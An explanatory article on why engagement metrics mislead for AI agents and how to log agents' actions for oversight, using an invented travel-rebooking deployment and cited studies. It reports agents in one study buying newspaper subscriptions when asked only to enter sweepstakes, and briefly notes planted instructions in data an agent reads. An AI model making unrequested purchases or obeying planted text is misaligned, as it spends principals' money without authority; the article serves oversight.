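# How to measure what AI agents do: authorisation, reversibility, intent and oversight in place of engagement metrics

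## What an AI agent does and what an engagement metric measures

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools to finish a task. Agents book travel, send email, edit files and spend money for people, and the organisations that run them need to know how well they do it. Many of those organisations already measure their websites and apps by clicks, sessions, time on site and retention. Analysts designed these measures to infer what interests human visitors, not to determine whether software did what someone asked, had permission to do it, or made a change that can't be undone.

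The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires a language model to direct its own process and tool use. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that human supervision is limited. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 products, probably has the most practical test. To qualify, a product had to manage at least three tool calls on its own, choose among its tools and have write access to a computer. Write access matters most for measurement because, as Staufer and colleagues point out, an agent can do damage directly, whereas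 a chatbot's answer often does damage when a person acts on it.

### One request, step by step

A hypothetical company gives its staff an agent for travel and expenses. All figures given for the company below are also invented. One employee has a flight to Lisbon on Monday evening, a hotel room for that night and a flight home on Tuesday. She types "rebook my trip, the meeting has moved".

Her message contains no new date, no flight number and no hotel. The agent has to find all of that, and it does so in a loop. In the description that Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. Each action is a tool call, meaning one request by the agent to a tool. A read only retrieves information and a write changes something. The run might go like this:

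| Call | What the agent requests | Kind | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The meeting's entry in the calendar | Read | Moved from Tuesday to Thursday morning |
| 2 | The flight reservation | Read | Out on Monday, home on Tuesday |
| 3 | The hotel booking | Read | One night, Monday |
| 4 | Direct flights out on Wednesday | Read | None left |
| 5 | One-stop flights out on Wednesday | Read | Two options |
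| 6 | Flights home on Thursday evening | Read | One direct flight |
| 7 | The company's travel policy | Read | The rules on fares and connections |
| 8 | A change to the flight reservation | Write | Confirmed |
| 9 | Rooms at the hotel on Wednesday | Read | One free |
| 10 | A change to the hotel booking | Write | Confirmed |

The agent then tells the employee what it has booked, and stops. It made call 5 only because call 4 returned no results. Unlike an ordinary script, the agent followed a sequence that no programmer wrote in advance. The loop can also end with a question. In Anthropic's example, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap amount, so it pauses and asks whether to fetch the expense policy.

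The ten calls make up one task, which is everything the agent does in response to one request from its principal. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the employee. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, takes the term "principal" from economics and from the common law of agency, in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. One of the problems Kolt carries over from those fields is information asymmetry. In the Lisbon trip, the employee sees a new itinerary but none of the ten calls that produced it.

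The company is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for monitoring it. The calendar, the airline's reservation system and the hotel's booking site are services, the systems on which the agent acts. The word "operator" has other meanings in the literature. In its guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic uses it for businesses that build on its platform, and counts them, along with users, among the principals. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses it for a user who does most of the planning and calls on the agent for help.

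Most tools are easy to classify as reads or writes. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen tools for the simulated airline in τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. Six clearly change something by booking, cancelling, sending a certificate, or updating flights, passengers or baggage. Another six look things up. The other two are a calculator and a transfer to a human agent, and anyone counting writes has to decide beforehand how to classify them.

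Labels on tools are not a reliable way to tell reads from writes. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets the maker of a tool mark it as read-only. The protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that software should treat an unmarked tool as one that writes and may be destructive. It also warns that the marks are only hints, because a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files. Operators who want a trustworthy count of writes therefore have to classify the tools themselves. Reads also matter, because a search through someone's email changes nothing but can bring private data, or instructions planted by an attacker, into a run that can also send messages out.

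An agent's mandate is the set of actions that the principal and the applicable rules allow. It determines whether the agent may make calls 8 and 10 without asking again. Operators differ on which actions need confirmation. Under the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the agent must list the details of any change to the booking database and get an explicit yes before making it.

### How a website counts engagement

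An engagement metric is a count or duration of user activity from which analysts infer interest or value. Definitions differ slightly between products, but those of Google Analytics, which is widely used, are representative.

The simplest engagement metric is the page view, which is counted each time a page loads. A session groups a visitor's activity into a visit. According to Google's *About Analytics sessions*, a session begins when someone views a page or opens an app with no session already running, and by default it ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Google's *[GA4] Session* defines an "engaged" session as one that lasts longer than ten seconds, includes at least two page views, or includes a key event (something the site's owner has marked as important, such as a purchase).

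Google's *User engagement* defines time on site as the time during which the page is in focus or the app is in the foreground, so time the visitor spends in another tab does not count, even if the page stays open. In an example from Google, one user visits for three minutes and later for five, and a second user visits for four minutes and later for six. Their totals are eight and ten minutes, so the average engagement time is nine minutes.

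Click-through rate is the number of clicks on an ad or listing divided by the number of times it appeared. Five clicks on 100 appearances give a rate of 5%.

Other metrics follow people over days and weeks. Daily active users are people active in the last 24 hours, and monthly active users are people active in the last 30 days. Google calls the ratio of daily to monthly users stickiness. A site with 3,500 daily and 72,000 monthly users has a stickiness of about 5%; if every monthly user came every day, it would be 100%. Retention is the share of a cohort, usually everyone who first arrived on a given day, that later returns. In the example from Google's *[GA4] Retention overview report*, four people first visit on 1 October. Three return the next day, two by 8 October and one by 31 October, so retention is 75%, 50% and 25% at one, seven and thirty days.

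These numbers are used as evidence of what people value. Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)* says that a high rate is a good indication that users find an ad helpful and relevant. The reasoning is roughly that people have limited attention and can leave a site at any moment, so someone who stays must value it more than whatever else they could do with that time. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for this way of inferring what people want from what they choose. The inference doesn't work for an agent that loads a page, because the agent gives up no time of its own.

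Well before AI agents, people disputed whether engagement shows that users benefit. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who emptied it was hoping someone would take it away. In the paper's model, a user who has finished a post or video wants another with probability *q*. Sessions then average 1/(1 − *q*) items, which is ten when *q* is 0.9. Longer sessions mean that *q* has risen, and if each item is worth more to the user than the time it takes, they also mean that the user is better off.

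The model also includes an impulsive self. With probability *p*, an item pulls the user straight on to the next one, whether or not the user's more thoughtful self is still getting anything out of it. Sessions therefore also lengthen when *p* rises, and some of the extra items take up time and give the user nothing in return. An analyst cannot tell from session length alone which of the two probabilities went up. Because the model is theoretical, it gives no estimate of how often platforms make this mistake, and for some content, which the paper likens to salad, offering more is the right choice. But in the model, even a platform that wants only to make its users happy can go wrong by trusting its engagement figures.

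### Property, proxy, instrument, validity

Social scientists have a vocabulary for problems like the one with the chips, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought it into the study of computer systems. Some properties are easy to observe, such as a person's height, which a ruler gives with small errors that average out over repeated tries. Others, such as socioeconomic status, can't be observed, so researchers have to infer them from something observable, called a proxy. Income is the usual proxy for socioeconomic status, and using it means assuming some definite relation between the two, whether or not anyone writes that assumption down. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the prediction of click-through rates "to infer attention" as a case where the property and its proxy have become hard to tell apart.

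An instrument is a defined procedure that turns observed behaviour into a reading. For agents, it may be a log query, a rule check, a test, or a second AI model that labels the logs. Validity is the extent to which the reading reflects the property it is meant to measure.

An instrument can measure its proxy perfectly and still lack validity. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case that Human Rights Watch reported from the British benefits system Universal Credit. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid within a rolling one-month window. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall within one window. The system would then add them correctly, but treat £2,000 as the monthly wage and cut the benefit.

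Reliability is a separate property, which a measure has if it gives the same answer under the same conditions. Google's help page on sessions gives an example of ordinary counting error. For one week, the standard reports show 1,463 sessions and a database export shows 1,501, because the reports use a faster method that estimates the total. A gap of 2.5% rarely matters, and Google can close it by counting exactly, but an exact count still wouldn't measure whether visitors liked what they saw.

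Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate four levels: a loose background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments, and the resulting measurements. For the Lisbon trip, the loose concept might be "the agent handles rebooking well", and the definition might be that the new itinerary gets the traveller to the meeting on time and within the travel policy. An instrument could be a query that compares arrival times with calendar entries and fares with the policy's limits, and the measurement would be the share of rebookings that pass.

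Keeping the levels apart separates disagreements about the definition from disagreements about the instrument. An employee who thinks a six-hour layover is not "handled well" objects to the definition, while an engineer who notices that the query ignores time zones objects to the instrument. The employee can make her case without knowing anything about databases, which Wallach and colleagues count among the framework's main advantages. They also insist that an instrument valid in one context may not be valid in another, so anyone who moves it has to examine it again. This applies to using a metric built for human visitors to measure agents.

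A word like "success" can also cover several properties. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) divides it into three: whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether it was right to commit when it did. The paper criticises researchers for treating automatic scores, the verdicts of AI judges and checks of the agent's log as if they all measured the same thing and differed only in accuracy. In the rebooking example, the agent could handle the task and respect the policy by finding a good flight within the rules, but still be wrong to buy it while the organisers were arguing about Thursday.

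### The invented deployment in numbers

In one month, the invented company's agent handles 5,000 tasks using 50,000 tool calls, of which 40,000 are reads and 10,000 are attempted writes. The attempted writes include those that a service refused or a check stopped before they took effect.

The average task therefore has ten tool calls, two of them writes, as does the Lisbon trip. Many tasks will differ from this average. A question about the nightly hotel cap may take a single read and no writes, while moving a team of twelve to a new conference date could take dozens of writes.

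Each of the three totals can be the denominator of an error rate. If fifty writes go wrong in the month, each in a different task, the error rate is 1% of tasks, 0.5% of attempted writes or 0.1% of tool calls. All three figures are correct, and an operator who wanted to look good would publish the last. It is also the easiest to lower without fixing anything, because an agent that looks up every reservation twice adds thousands of harmless reads to the number of tool calls.

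## Why engagement metrics mislead when an agent acts

Suppose the agent in the Lisbon example rebooks the flights through the airline's public website. It opens the reservation, runs three searches and submits a change. Under Google's rules, this counts as an engaged session with about five page views, plus a key event if the airline has marked itinerary changes as important, even though the employee saw none of those pages. The airline's analytics would look the same if the agent had moved her flights to the wrong date.

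### Clicks that cost nobody any attention

An agent's click costs its principal a little money but doesn't require their attention. Where the agent clicks depends largely on what the principal asked for and how the page presents its options to a machine.

Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, tested this on a working copy of an Austrian newspaper's website, which they filled with banners, videos, cookie notices and paywalls. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each attempted ten tasks ten times, for a total of 300 trials. The models worked through Browser Use, a tool that relies mainly on the page's underlying code.

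Four of the tasks could lead to a subscription. In the 120 runs of those tasks, the agents clicked an "Order Now" strip at the bottom of the screen 79 times and a "Subscribe" link in the header 40 times. In the remaining run, Gemini entered the subscription page's address directly. No agent clicked the side banners, which led to the same place but were linked images with no button in the code. When the researchers gave both side banners identical markup and a button, the agents used the left one every time, apparently because it was the first suitable button they came to. An advertiser looking at click-through rates would conclude that readers preferred the left banner.

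OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works from an image of the page, went to the header link in all 30 of its runs, so reading code does not fully explain the result. The study is small, with one site and ten runs per condition, but the effects were close to all or nothing, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT A/B*, compared agents with people on Amazon's live shopping site. Their system gives each agent a persona and an intention, such as finding a discounted Bluetooth speaker for under $30. With the site's ordinary list of search filters, 500 agents and a million human customers behaved as follows:

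| Average per session | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 |
| Clicks on products | 6.96 | 1.87 |
| Clicks on filters | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| All actions | 15.96 | 6.05 |

People took about 26 actions per purchase, and agents took between seven and eight. An analyst who treats a long, busy session as a sign of interest would rank the agents far below the people, even though the agents bought more often.

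Lu and colleagues argue that agents can still help designers test a page before real customers see it. When they shortened the filter list, 414 of 500 agents bought something, compared with 403 of 500 with the full list, and a parallel test on people found a change in the same direction. They report the difference between the two groups of agents as statistically significant, but an ordinary chi-squared test on those counts gives a statistic of about 0.8, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The agreement with the human test may therefore be due to chance.

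Both experiments date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used. Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, describes tests that began in November 2025 and warns readers to treat the findings as version-specific. A scenario that failed in December might pass now, and a new model might fail somewhere else. The 2025 percentages therefore probably don't apply to current models, but there is still reason to distrust the clicks, because an agent's clicks don't reflect human attention, however good the model is.

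### One request, many visits

In June 2026, Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of web traffic, reported that bots were requesting more web pages than people. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the bots' share as 57.5%. In November, *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) reported that Quantable, an analytics firm with a new detection service, had found that 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days were AI agents browsing on a person's behalf.

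Both figures can be right, because they are shares of different things:

| Share | What it counts | Out of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.5% | Bots of every kind | Requests for web pages, Cloudflare | Osmonbekov |
| 39% | Bots of every kind | Requests for JSON, a data format that page scripts often load, Cloudflare | Packer |
| 44% | Bots of every kind | Visitors whose browser runs JavaScript, Quantable | Packer |
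| 0.2% | AI agents acting for a person | The same visitors, Quantable | Packer |

Automated requests can make up most of a website's traffic even when agents are a tiny share of its visitors. In an invented example, a website has 1,000 visitors with full browsers in one day, of whom 558 are people, 440 are bots and two are agents. The people load three pages each, the bots one and the agents five, which makes 1,674 human requests and 450 automated ones. Crawlers that don't run JavaScript, and so aren't counted as visitors, fetch another 1,800 pages. Automated requests then total 2,250 out of 3,924, or about 57%, while agents are still 0.2% of visitors.

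Neither sample is representative. Packer's service was two months old and had a few dozen customers, and Packer points out that site owners tend to sign up for it or Cloudflare because they already suspect a bot problem. There is also no agreed definition. Thales, a French security company, says bots overtook people in 2023.

In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Rynne Whitnah points out that scrapers and search-engine indexing have long made up a large part of automated traffic. Sandi Besen, a researcher at IBM, adds that a single question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. A person who used to run one search and read two results may now cause dozens of page loads without being any more interested in the subject.

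Counts of sessions and users are no more reliable than page views. The Lisbon request produces one visit to the airline's site and another to the hotel's. If the agent pauses to ask the employee about a connection and she takes 40 minutes to answer, Google's default 30-minute cut-off splits the airline visit in two. If the agent starts each task in a fresh browser with no cookies, the airline's analytics will probably record a new user each time and a retention rate of zero. If the agent uses the airline's programming interface instead of its website, browser-based analytics will record nothing.

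Growth rates also tend to be large when the starting total is small. Osmonbekov cites a security firm's estimate that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. Packer compares extrapolating from such rates to a father projecting his baby's growth and expecting the child to be 17 feet tall at age three.

### Who pressed the button?

On 29 October 2026 Microsoft published an analysis from Clarity, its free web analytics platform. Checkout appeared in 25.21% of sessions that involved an AI agent and 14.65% of sessions by people alone. Rijo (2026), in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*, examined the method and found several reasons not to conclude that agents are more inclined to buy.

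The analysis covers 230,511 sites from 13 August to 9 September. Clarity classed a session as agentic when it detected a browser agent from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, but the study does not describe how it detected these agents. Clarity then compared how often each kind of session contained "Smart Events", such as checkouts, form submissions, searches and logins. Its software infers the automatic events from button text and interaction patterns, and its guide lists false positives among the limitations. Site owners can also hide, customise or add events, so "checkout" may not mean the same thing on every site.

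A more basic problem is that Clarity cannot split a session at the point where an agent hands control back to the person, as Microsoft acknowledges. Agents often do this at a login, a payment card or a confirmation. The 25.21% is therefore the share of sessions in which an agent took part and either the agent or a person apparently reached a checkout. A shop may not care which of them did, but the agent's operator has to, because a purchase that the employee confirmed herself raises different questions about permission from one that the agent made alone.

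Comparing agents with people would be unfair even if agents had made every click. People browse shops with no plan to buy anything, but Packer notes that an agent is usually on a site because someone sent it there to do a task. A higher checkout rate for agents may only reflect which tasks people choose to delegate.

Rijo also questions how many sessions the percentages are based on. Microsoft reports 5.2 million agent sessions, but the published percentages appear to be based on about 1.2 million. Checkout would have appeared in about 1.3 million sessions on the larger base and about 300,000 on the smaller one. If the other four million sessions contained no Smart Events, which is only one possible explanation, checkout appeared in about 6% of all agent sessions. The human figure might then need a similar correction, so the gap between agents and people could remain even though both rates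 would be lower.

Microsoft Clarity's newer *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026) covers purchases on 979 shopping sites from 18 to 30 November, chosen from those with the most agent traffic. Clarity detected a purchase in 10,251 of about 5.1 million agent sessions, or 0.2%. These sessions, too, may include a handover to a person. On the busiest day there were 497,870 agent sessions and about 546 million human ones, a ratio of roughly 1 to 1,100.

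It is hard to reconcile a checkout in a quarter of sessions with a purchase in a fifth of one percent. The sites differ, and the later data include Meta's agent Muse, which the earlier study did not detect. But OpenAI's agents are in both, and their purchase rate in November was just 0.17%. Perhaps many agents fill a basket and stop, and the person pays later in another browser, where the sale counts as human. The software may also mistake other buttons for checkout. The totals alone can't show which explanation is right, but they do show that the Amazon simulation, in which 81% of agents bought something, predicts little about real use. Those agents were told to shop, while Microsoft Clarity concludes that people mostly use real agents for browsing and research.

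### Long runs and silent users

Suppose an agent makes forty tool calls on a task that usually takes ten. It may be doing useful work, such as rebooking a whole team for a new conference date, or it may be repeating a search that fails each time because someone mistyped an airport code. The call count and the time spent are the same in both cases.

George Sivulka, who runs the AI company Hebbia, thinks AI agents often call themselves again and again to make up for bad instructions. He calls this "looping" in Lichtenberg (2026), *'You just hired a million bad employees'*, and estimates that only one employee in a hundred knows how to give an AI the context it needs. The estimate is the impression of a founder whose clients are large firms, and he gives no data to support it. Still, looping is plausible, and it would make an agent's activity rise as the quality of its instructions fell.

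Short runs are just as hard to interpret. An agent that finishes in four calls may have been efficient, or it may have skipped the travel policy.

Session length was already ambiguous for human visitors, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. When an agent visits a site, the user may not have been there. Osmonbekov cites a warning from the marketing firm Seer Interactive that agents' browsers can inflate engagement and lower the bounce rate, the share of visits that end almost at once. A site owner could easily mistake these changes for the success of a new page design.

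A user's silence doesn't show whether the agent did the task well. The employee who reads "your trip is rebooked" and says nothing may be satisfied, but she may not have looked at the itinerary yet, or she may have noticed the six-hour layover and fixed it herself by phone. *What 27,000 AI sessions taught us about how people use agents*, by Amplitude, which sells analytics software, offers some evidence from the company's own data. Amplitude classed 93% of the sessions as successful, but only 42% went smoothly, and nearly a third succeeded only because the user corrected the agent. Most sessions had no thumbs-up or thumbs-down, regardless of how they went.

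The corrected sessions presumably contained more messages and lasted longer than the uncorrected ones, so that third of sessions would look better than the rest on a dashboard of messages per session or time in the app. To find corrections, an operator has to read what users typed or count how often people interrupt a run, as Anthropic has done for its own agents.

Retention has a similar weakness inside a company. People can stop using a public website they dislike, but an employee may return to the travel agent every month because the expense rules leave her no other way to book. Her return then reflects the company's preference more than her own.

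### A deletion counts like a page view

An activity total counts every event equally. In the invented deployment's 50,000 monthly tool calls, checking the calendar and cancelling a director's flight each count as one. If a faulty update led the agent to cancel 20 bookings that nobody wanted cancelled, the month's total would rise by 0.04%, too little for anyone watching it to notice.

Rates that combine several kinds of event have the same defect. Microsoft Clarity's November figures include an "interaction rate", the share of sessions with at least one action, such as putting an item in the basket or starting checkout. Google's agents had a higher interaction rate than Anthropic's, 44.54% against 39.01%, but a lower rate of detected purchases, 0.09% of sessions against 0.71%. The exact ratio between the purchase rates, about eight to one, means little because Google's figure rests on just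 63 sessions with a purchase, but the two measures still rank the agents in opposite orders.

To make engagement metrics more useful, a site's owner can give important events more weight, for example by marking purchases as key events in Google Analytics. This helps a shop find its sales among its page views, but it does not show whether anyone wanted a particular purchase.

In one task, Nitu and colleagues told agents to look for sweepstakes on the newspaper's site and sign up for any they found. When entry required a purchase, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought a subscription in every trial, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 70% of trials. The researchers had supplied invented card details "if you need it", because the models had often refused to continue without them, so the agents had some reason to think they could pay. But the request to enter a contest did not mention a subscription.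 Operator declined all tasks of this kind.

The newspaper's analytics would have recorded each subscription as a conversion, the most valuable event on the site, even if the person wanted to enter a draw and got an unexpected bill. Weights based only on event type cannot distinguish that subscription from one the person wanted, because they don't take into account what the person had asked for and allowed. How bad the mistake is depends on whether the newspaper will cancel the subscription and refund the person.

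### When the count becomes the target

Engagement metrics also become less reliable once people know that someone is tracking these figures, because a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Agents make the problem worse because they can produce activity all night, whereas an employee who wants to look busy has to sit there and click.

In 2026, several large companies found that token use can be a misleading metric. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each is about three quarters of a word, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). That spring, technology executives promoted high token use as a mark of a good employee. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

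A Meta employee built a leaderboard, Claudeonomics, that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by tokens consumed. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports a total of more than 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period. That is about 700 million tokens per worker, or some 500 million words, and people can't have looked at more than a small fraction of them.

Amazon set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and a group of employees created a ranking called Kirorank. Staff then gave agents unnecessary work to climb it, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one after managers complained about that employee's low AI use. A count can evidently become a target without anyone in charge making it one, since Amazon had told staff that token use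 would not affect their performance reviews. Several suspected that managers were looking at it anyway.

The padding created risk as well as expense. Amazon's internal tool MeshClaw let agents deploy code, work with internal systems and send messages on an employee's behalf. HCAMag points out that an agent running a pointless task to raise a score still takes real actions in real systems. Each of these runs could have broken something while doing work that nobody needed.

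Companies soon changed course. Amazon closed the ranking, and a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, reportedly asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". By mid-June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were capping use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). They did so mostly to save money. The heaviest corporate users were spending $7,500 per employee per month, and Uber had used up its annual token budget in four months.

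Heavy token use may well have gone along with good work when nobody was competing over it. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. Gil Luria, an analyst who criticised Amazon's leaderboard, also thinks most people won't change how they work without some incentive. The reporting, much of which relies on anonymous employees, establishes that people padded their totals but not what share of the tokens was padding.

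Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This is closer to what the company wants, but someone still has to decide which code is meaningful, and a developer whose standing depends on regular deployments can presumably split one change into three deployments.

### What the counts are still good for

Most of these problems come from using activity as evidence of something else, such as satisfaction or good work. Where activity is itself the thing that someone wants to know about, a count is a perfectly good instrument, provided that the analyst has separated agents, other bots and people. The separation is difficult in its own right: Akamai, an internet security company, found that its detection model tends to mistake people who click one link and leave for agents. For the invented company and the services its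 agent visits, reasonable uses include these:

| Question | Count that can answer it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Are more employees using the travel agent? | Employees with at least one task in the month | Whether they had another way to book |
| How many servers does the airline need? | Requests per minute, whoever sends them | What the requests were for |
| What does the hotel earn through agents? | Paid bookings in sessions with an agent | Who confirmed them, and whether the guest wanted them |
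| What does the travel agent cost to run? | Tokens and tool calls per task | Whether the result was worth the price |

Adoption is probably the strongest case. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, the AI company Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, from July to October 2025. On average, users in the first group to get access were twice as likely to try the agent as those who arrived when Comet opened to everyone, and they made nine times as many requests to it. Counting only adopters would have missed most of that difference.

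Yang and colleagues also sorted requests by purpose. Productivity tasks made up 36% and learning 21%, and in the short term users tended to stay with the same kind of task. This information would help a company decide which tools to connect to its agent. Usage data work well for the study's questions of who uses agents, how intensively and for what, but they don't show whether the agent did the tasks properly.

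Requests are the right unit for measuring server load, and the sender's motives don't matter. A crawler's page load takes up capacity just as a person's does, so someone who pays for servers should care more about Cloudflare's 57.5% than about Packer's 0.2%. These requests have to be counted on the server. MediaPost's *Microsoft Exposes AI Bot Site Traffic* explains that Clarity takes its bot figures from server-side logs because analytics code in the visitor's browser cannot detect that activity.

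Counts of crawler requests and human visits are more useful when compared. In August 2026, Clarity began showing site owners the ratio of the two for each AI company (PPC Land, 2026). The ratio shows a publisher how much material a company's crawlers take for every reader its products send back. This helps the publisher decide whether to block the crawler, without treating its requests as signs of interest.

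Sales figures remain meaningful because a shop earns the same revenue whether a person or an agent makes the purchase. Over the Black Friday weekend, Meta paid Muse users $25 after their first $100 purchase. Muse's daily sessions rose 53% above the average of the previous nine days, and its sessions with a detected purchase nearly doubled. Meta can reasonably conclude that the offer worked, although some of the rise must have come from the holiday, since human traffic also rose. The payment is a good reason not to read the extra visits as a sign that shoppers liked the agent more than before.

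The older metrics also keep their usual meaning, and their usual limits, for people who arrive at a site after an AI system has recommended it, because these people are spending their own time. Microsoft Clarity's *The Next 5 Years of Clarity* found that such referrals grew by 155% in eight months, while those from search grew by 24%. These visitors were still under 1% of the total, but they signed up or subscribed at higher rates than visitors from search or social media.

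Analytics companies have started to treat agents separately. *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse* (Naghdy, 2026) describes a dashboard that Clarity introduced in November 2026 to count agents' visits, searches, bookings and checkouts. Clarity also offers simulations in which an agent attempts a set task on the owner's site, at first only in shopping and travel. The owner learns whether the agent completed the task, how long it took and how many interactions it needed. Knowing whether the agent completed the task makes the other two measures much easier to interpret. Forty interactions suggest a clumsy website if the agent made the right booking, but they suggest that agents can't use the site if it made none.

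## Recording who acted and what changed

To judge whether an agent made the right booking, an operator has to know what the agent booked, for whom and on what authority. An action record includes these details, which activity counts omit. It is a linked log of the whole task, usually with one entry for each tool call. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses such logs as one of three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used, along with agent identifiers and real-time monitoring.

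### One complete entry

Call 8 of the Lisbon trip is the change to the flight reservation. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for call 8 | What the operator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Employee 2041 | Whom the agent acted for, and whom to ask about it |
| Agent and version | Travel agent 3.2, with the exact model name | Whether a run of errors began with an update |
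| Task identifier | Task 4127, call 8 | Which calls belong together |
| Tool and arguments | Change reservation: out on 11 March, home on 12 March | Whether the agent asked for the right flights |
| Authority relied on | The employee's message; the travel policy's rule on changing one's own trips | Anything to compare the action with |
| Approval | None requested | Whether a person agreed to this particular change |
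| State before | Out on Monday 9 March, home on Tuesday 10 March | What the change replaced |
| State after | Out on Wednesday 11 March with one stop, home on Thursday 12 March | Whether the change took effect |
| Result | Confirmed by the airline | Which attempts a service refused or a check stopped |
| Time | 6 March 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | The order of events, such as whether an approval came before the write |

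If the agent requested no approval, the entry has to record that explicitly, because an investigator who finds the approval field empty can't tell whether nobody asked the employee or the software lost her answer. The authority field records only what the agent relied on, and whether that was sufficient has to be judged separately.

The two state fields take the most work. The agent read the reservation at call 2, but the airline may have changed it since, so the logging software should read it again just before the write. Afterwards, the software should read the new reservation back from the airline rather than copy the flights from the arguments, which show only what the agent asked for. Any attempt to undo the change would also start from the saved earlier state.

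With 10,000 attempted writes a month, these checks require 20,000 reads. The company should exclude them from its count of 50,000 tool calls, because the extra reads would make its error rate per call look lower.

### Linking calls into a task

If the travel agent starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to handle the hotel, calls 9 and 10 come from the sub-agent, which may run on another company's model. To link those calls to the original task, the operator's software creates a task identifier when the employee's message arrives and passes it on with every call and handover. Each entry also records its parent, the step that started it. An investigator can then trace the hotel change back through the handover and the travel agent to the employee's message.

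If the identifier is lost at the handover, one task is counted as two. If this happened to every task, an error rate of 1% of tasks would appear as 0.5%, and the agent would seem twice as reliable as it is.

Many tools already give each conversation an identifier, but the operator still needs its own task number because one conversation can contain several tasks. If the employee asks about her hotel cap in the same chat an hour later, that is a new request and therefore a new task. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, uses a conversation identifier to group an agent's activity and asks for a unique name for each agent in a workflow. This distinguishes the travel agent from its sub-agent, but doesn't separate the employee's two requests.

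The company that provides the model often can't do this linking. It receives requests for text, and unless the operator labels them, it may not know which ones belong to the same task. When the operator's software carries out the tool calls, the provider sees the call the model requested and whatever the software reports back, but not the airline's reservation. If the sub-agent uses a rival's model, each provider has a record of only part of the task.

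### What OpenTelemetry covers

Operators can use an existing format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data software produces about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Each span can name a parent, and spans that share an identifier form a trace, which is the structure needed to record a task with sub-agents.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for agents, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds those for tool calls. They cover about half of the action record:

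| Part of the action record | What the OpenTelemetry conventions provide |
|---|---|
| Principal | No field |
| Agent and version | Identifier, name and version, where available |
| Task | Conversation identifier, where available |
| Tool | Name and call identifier |
| Arguments and returned result | Optional fields, off by default |
| Authority and approval | No field |
| State before and after | No field |
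| Failure | Type of error |
| Time | Start and end of each span |

OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered. In their examples, a request for "gpt-4" gets an answer from "gpt-4-0613". An operator needs the second name to tell whether an update caused a problem.

Under the default settings, the entry for call 8 would show that the travel agent used the tool for changing reservations, how long the call took and that no error occurred. The entry would look the same if the agent had booked the wrong Wednesday. The company therefore has to turn on logging of arguments and results, and add its own fields for the principal, the authority, the approval and the two states.

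The company also has to check whether its monitoring system keeps only a sample of traces. Many systems do this to save money, and a sample is enough to measure things like how fast the tools respond. At a 10% sampling rate, however, the company would lose the records of about 9,000 of its 10,000 attempted writes each month, and any particular bad cancellation would have a 90% chance of going unrecorded.

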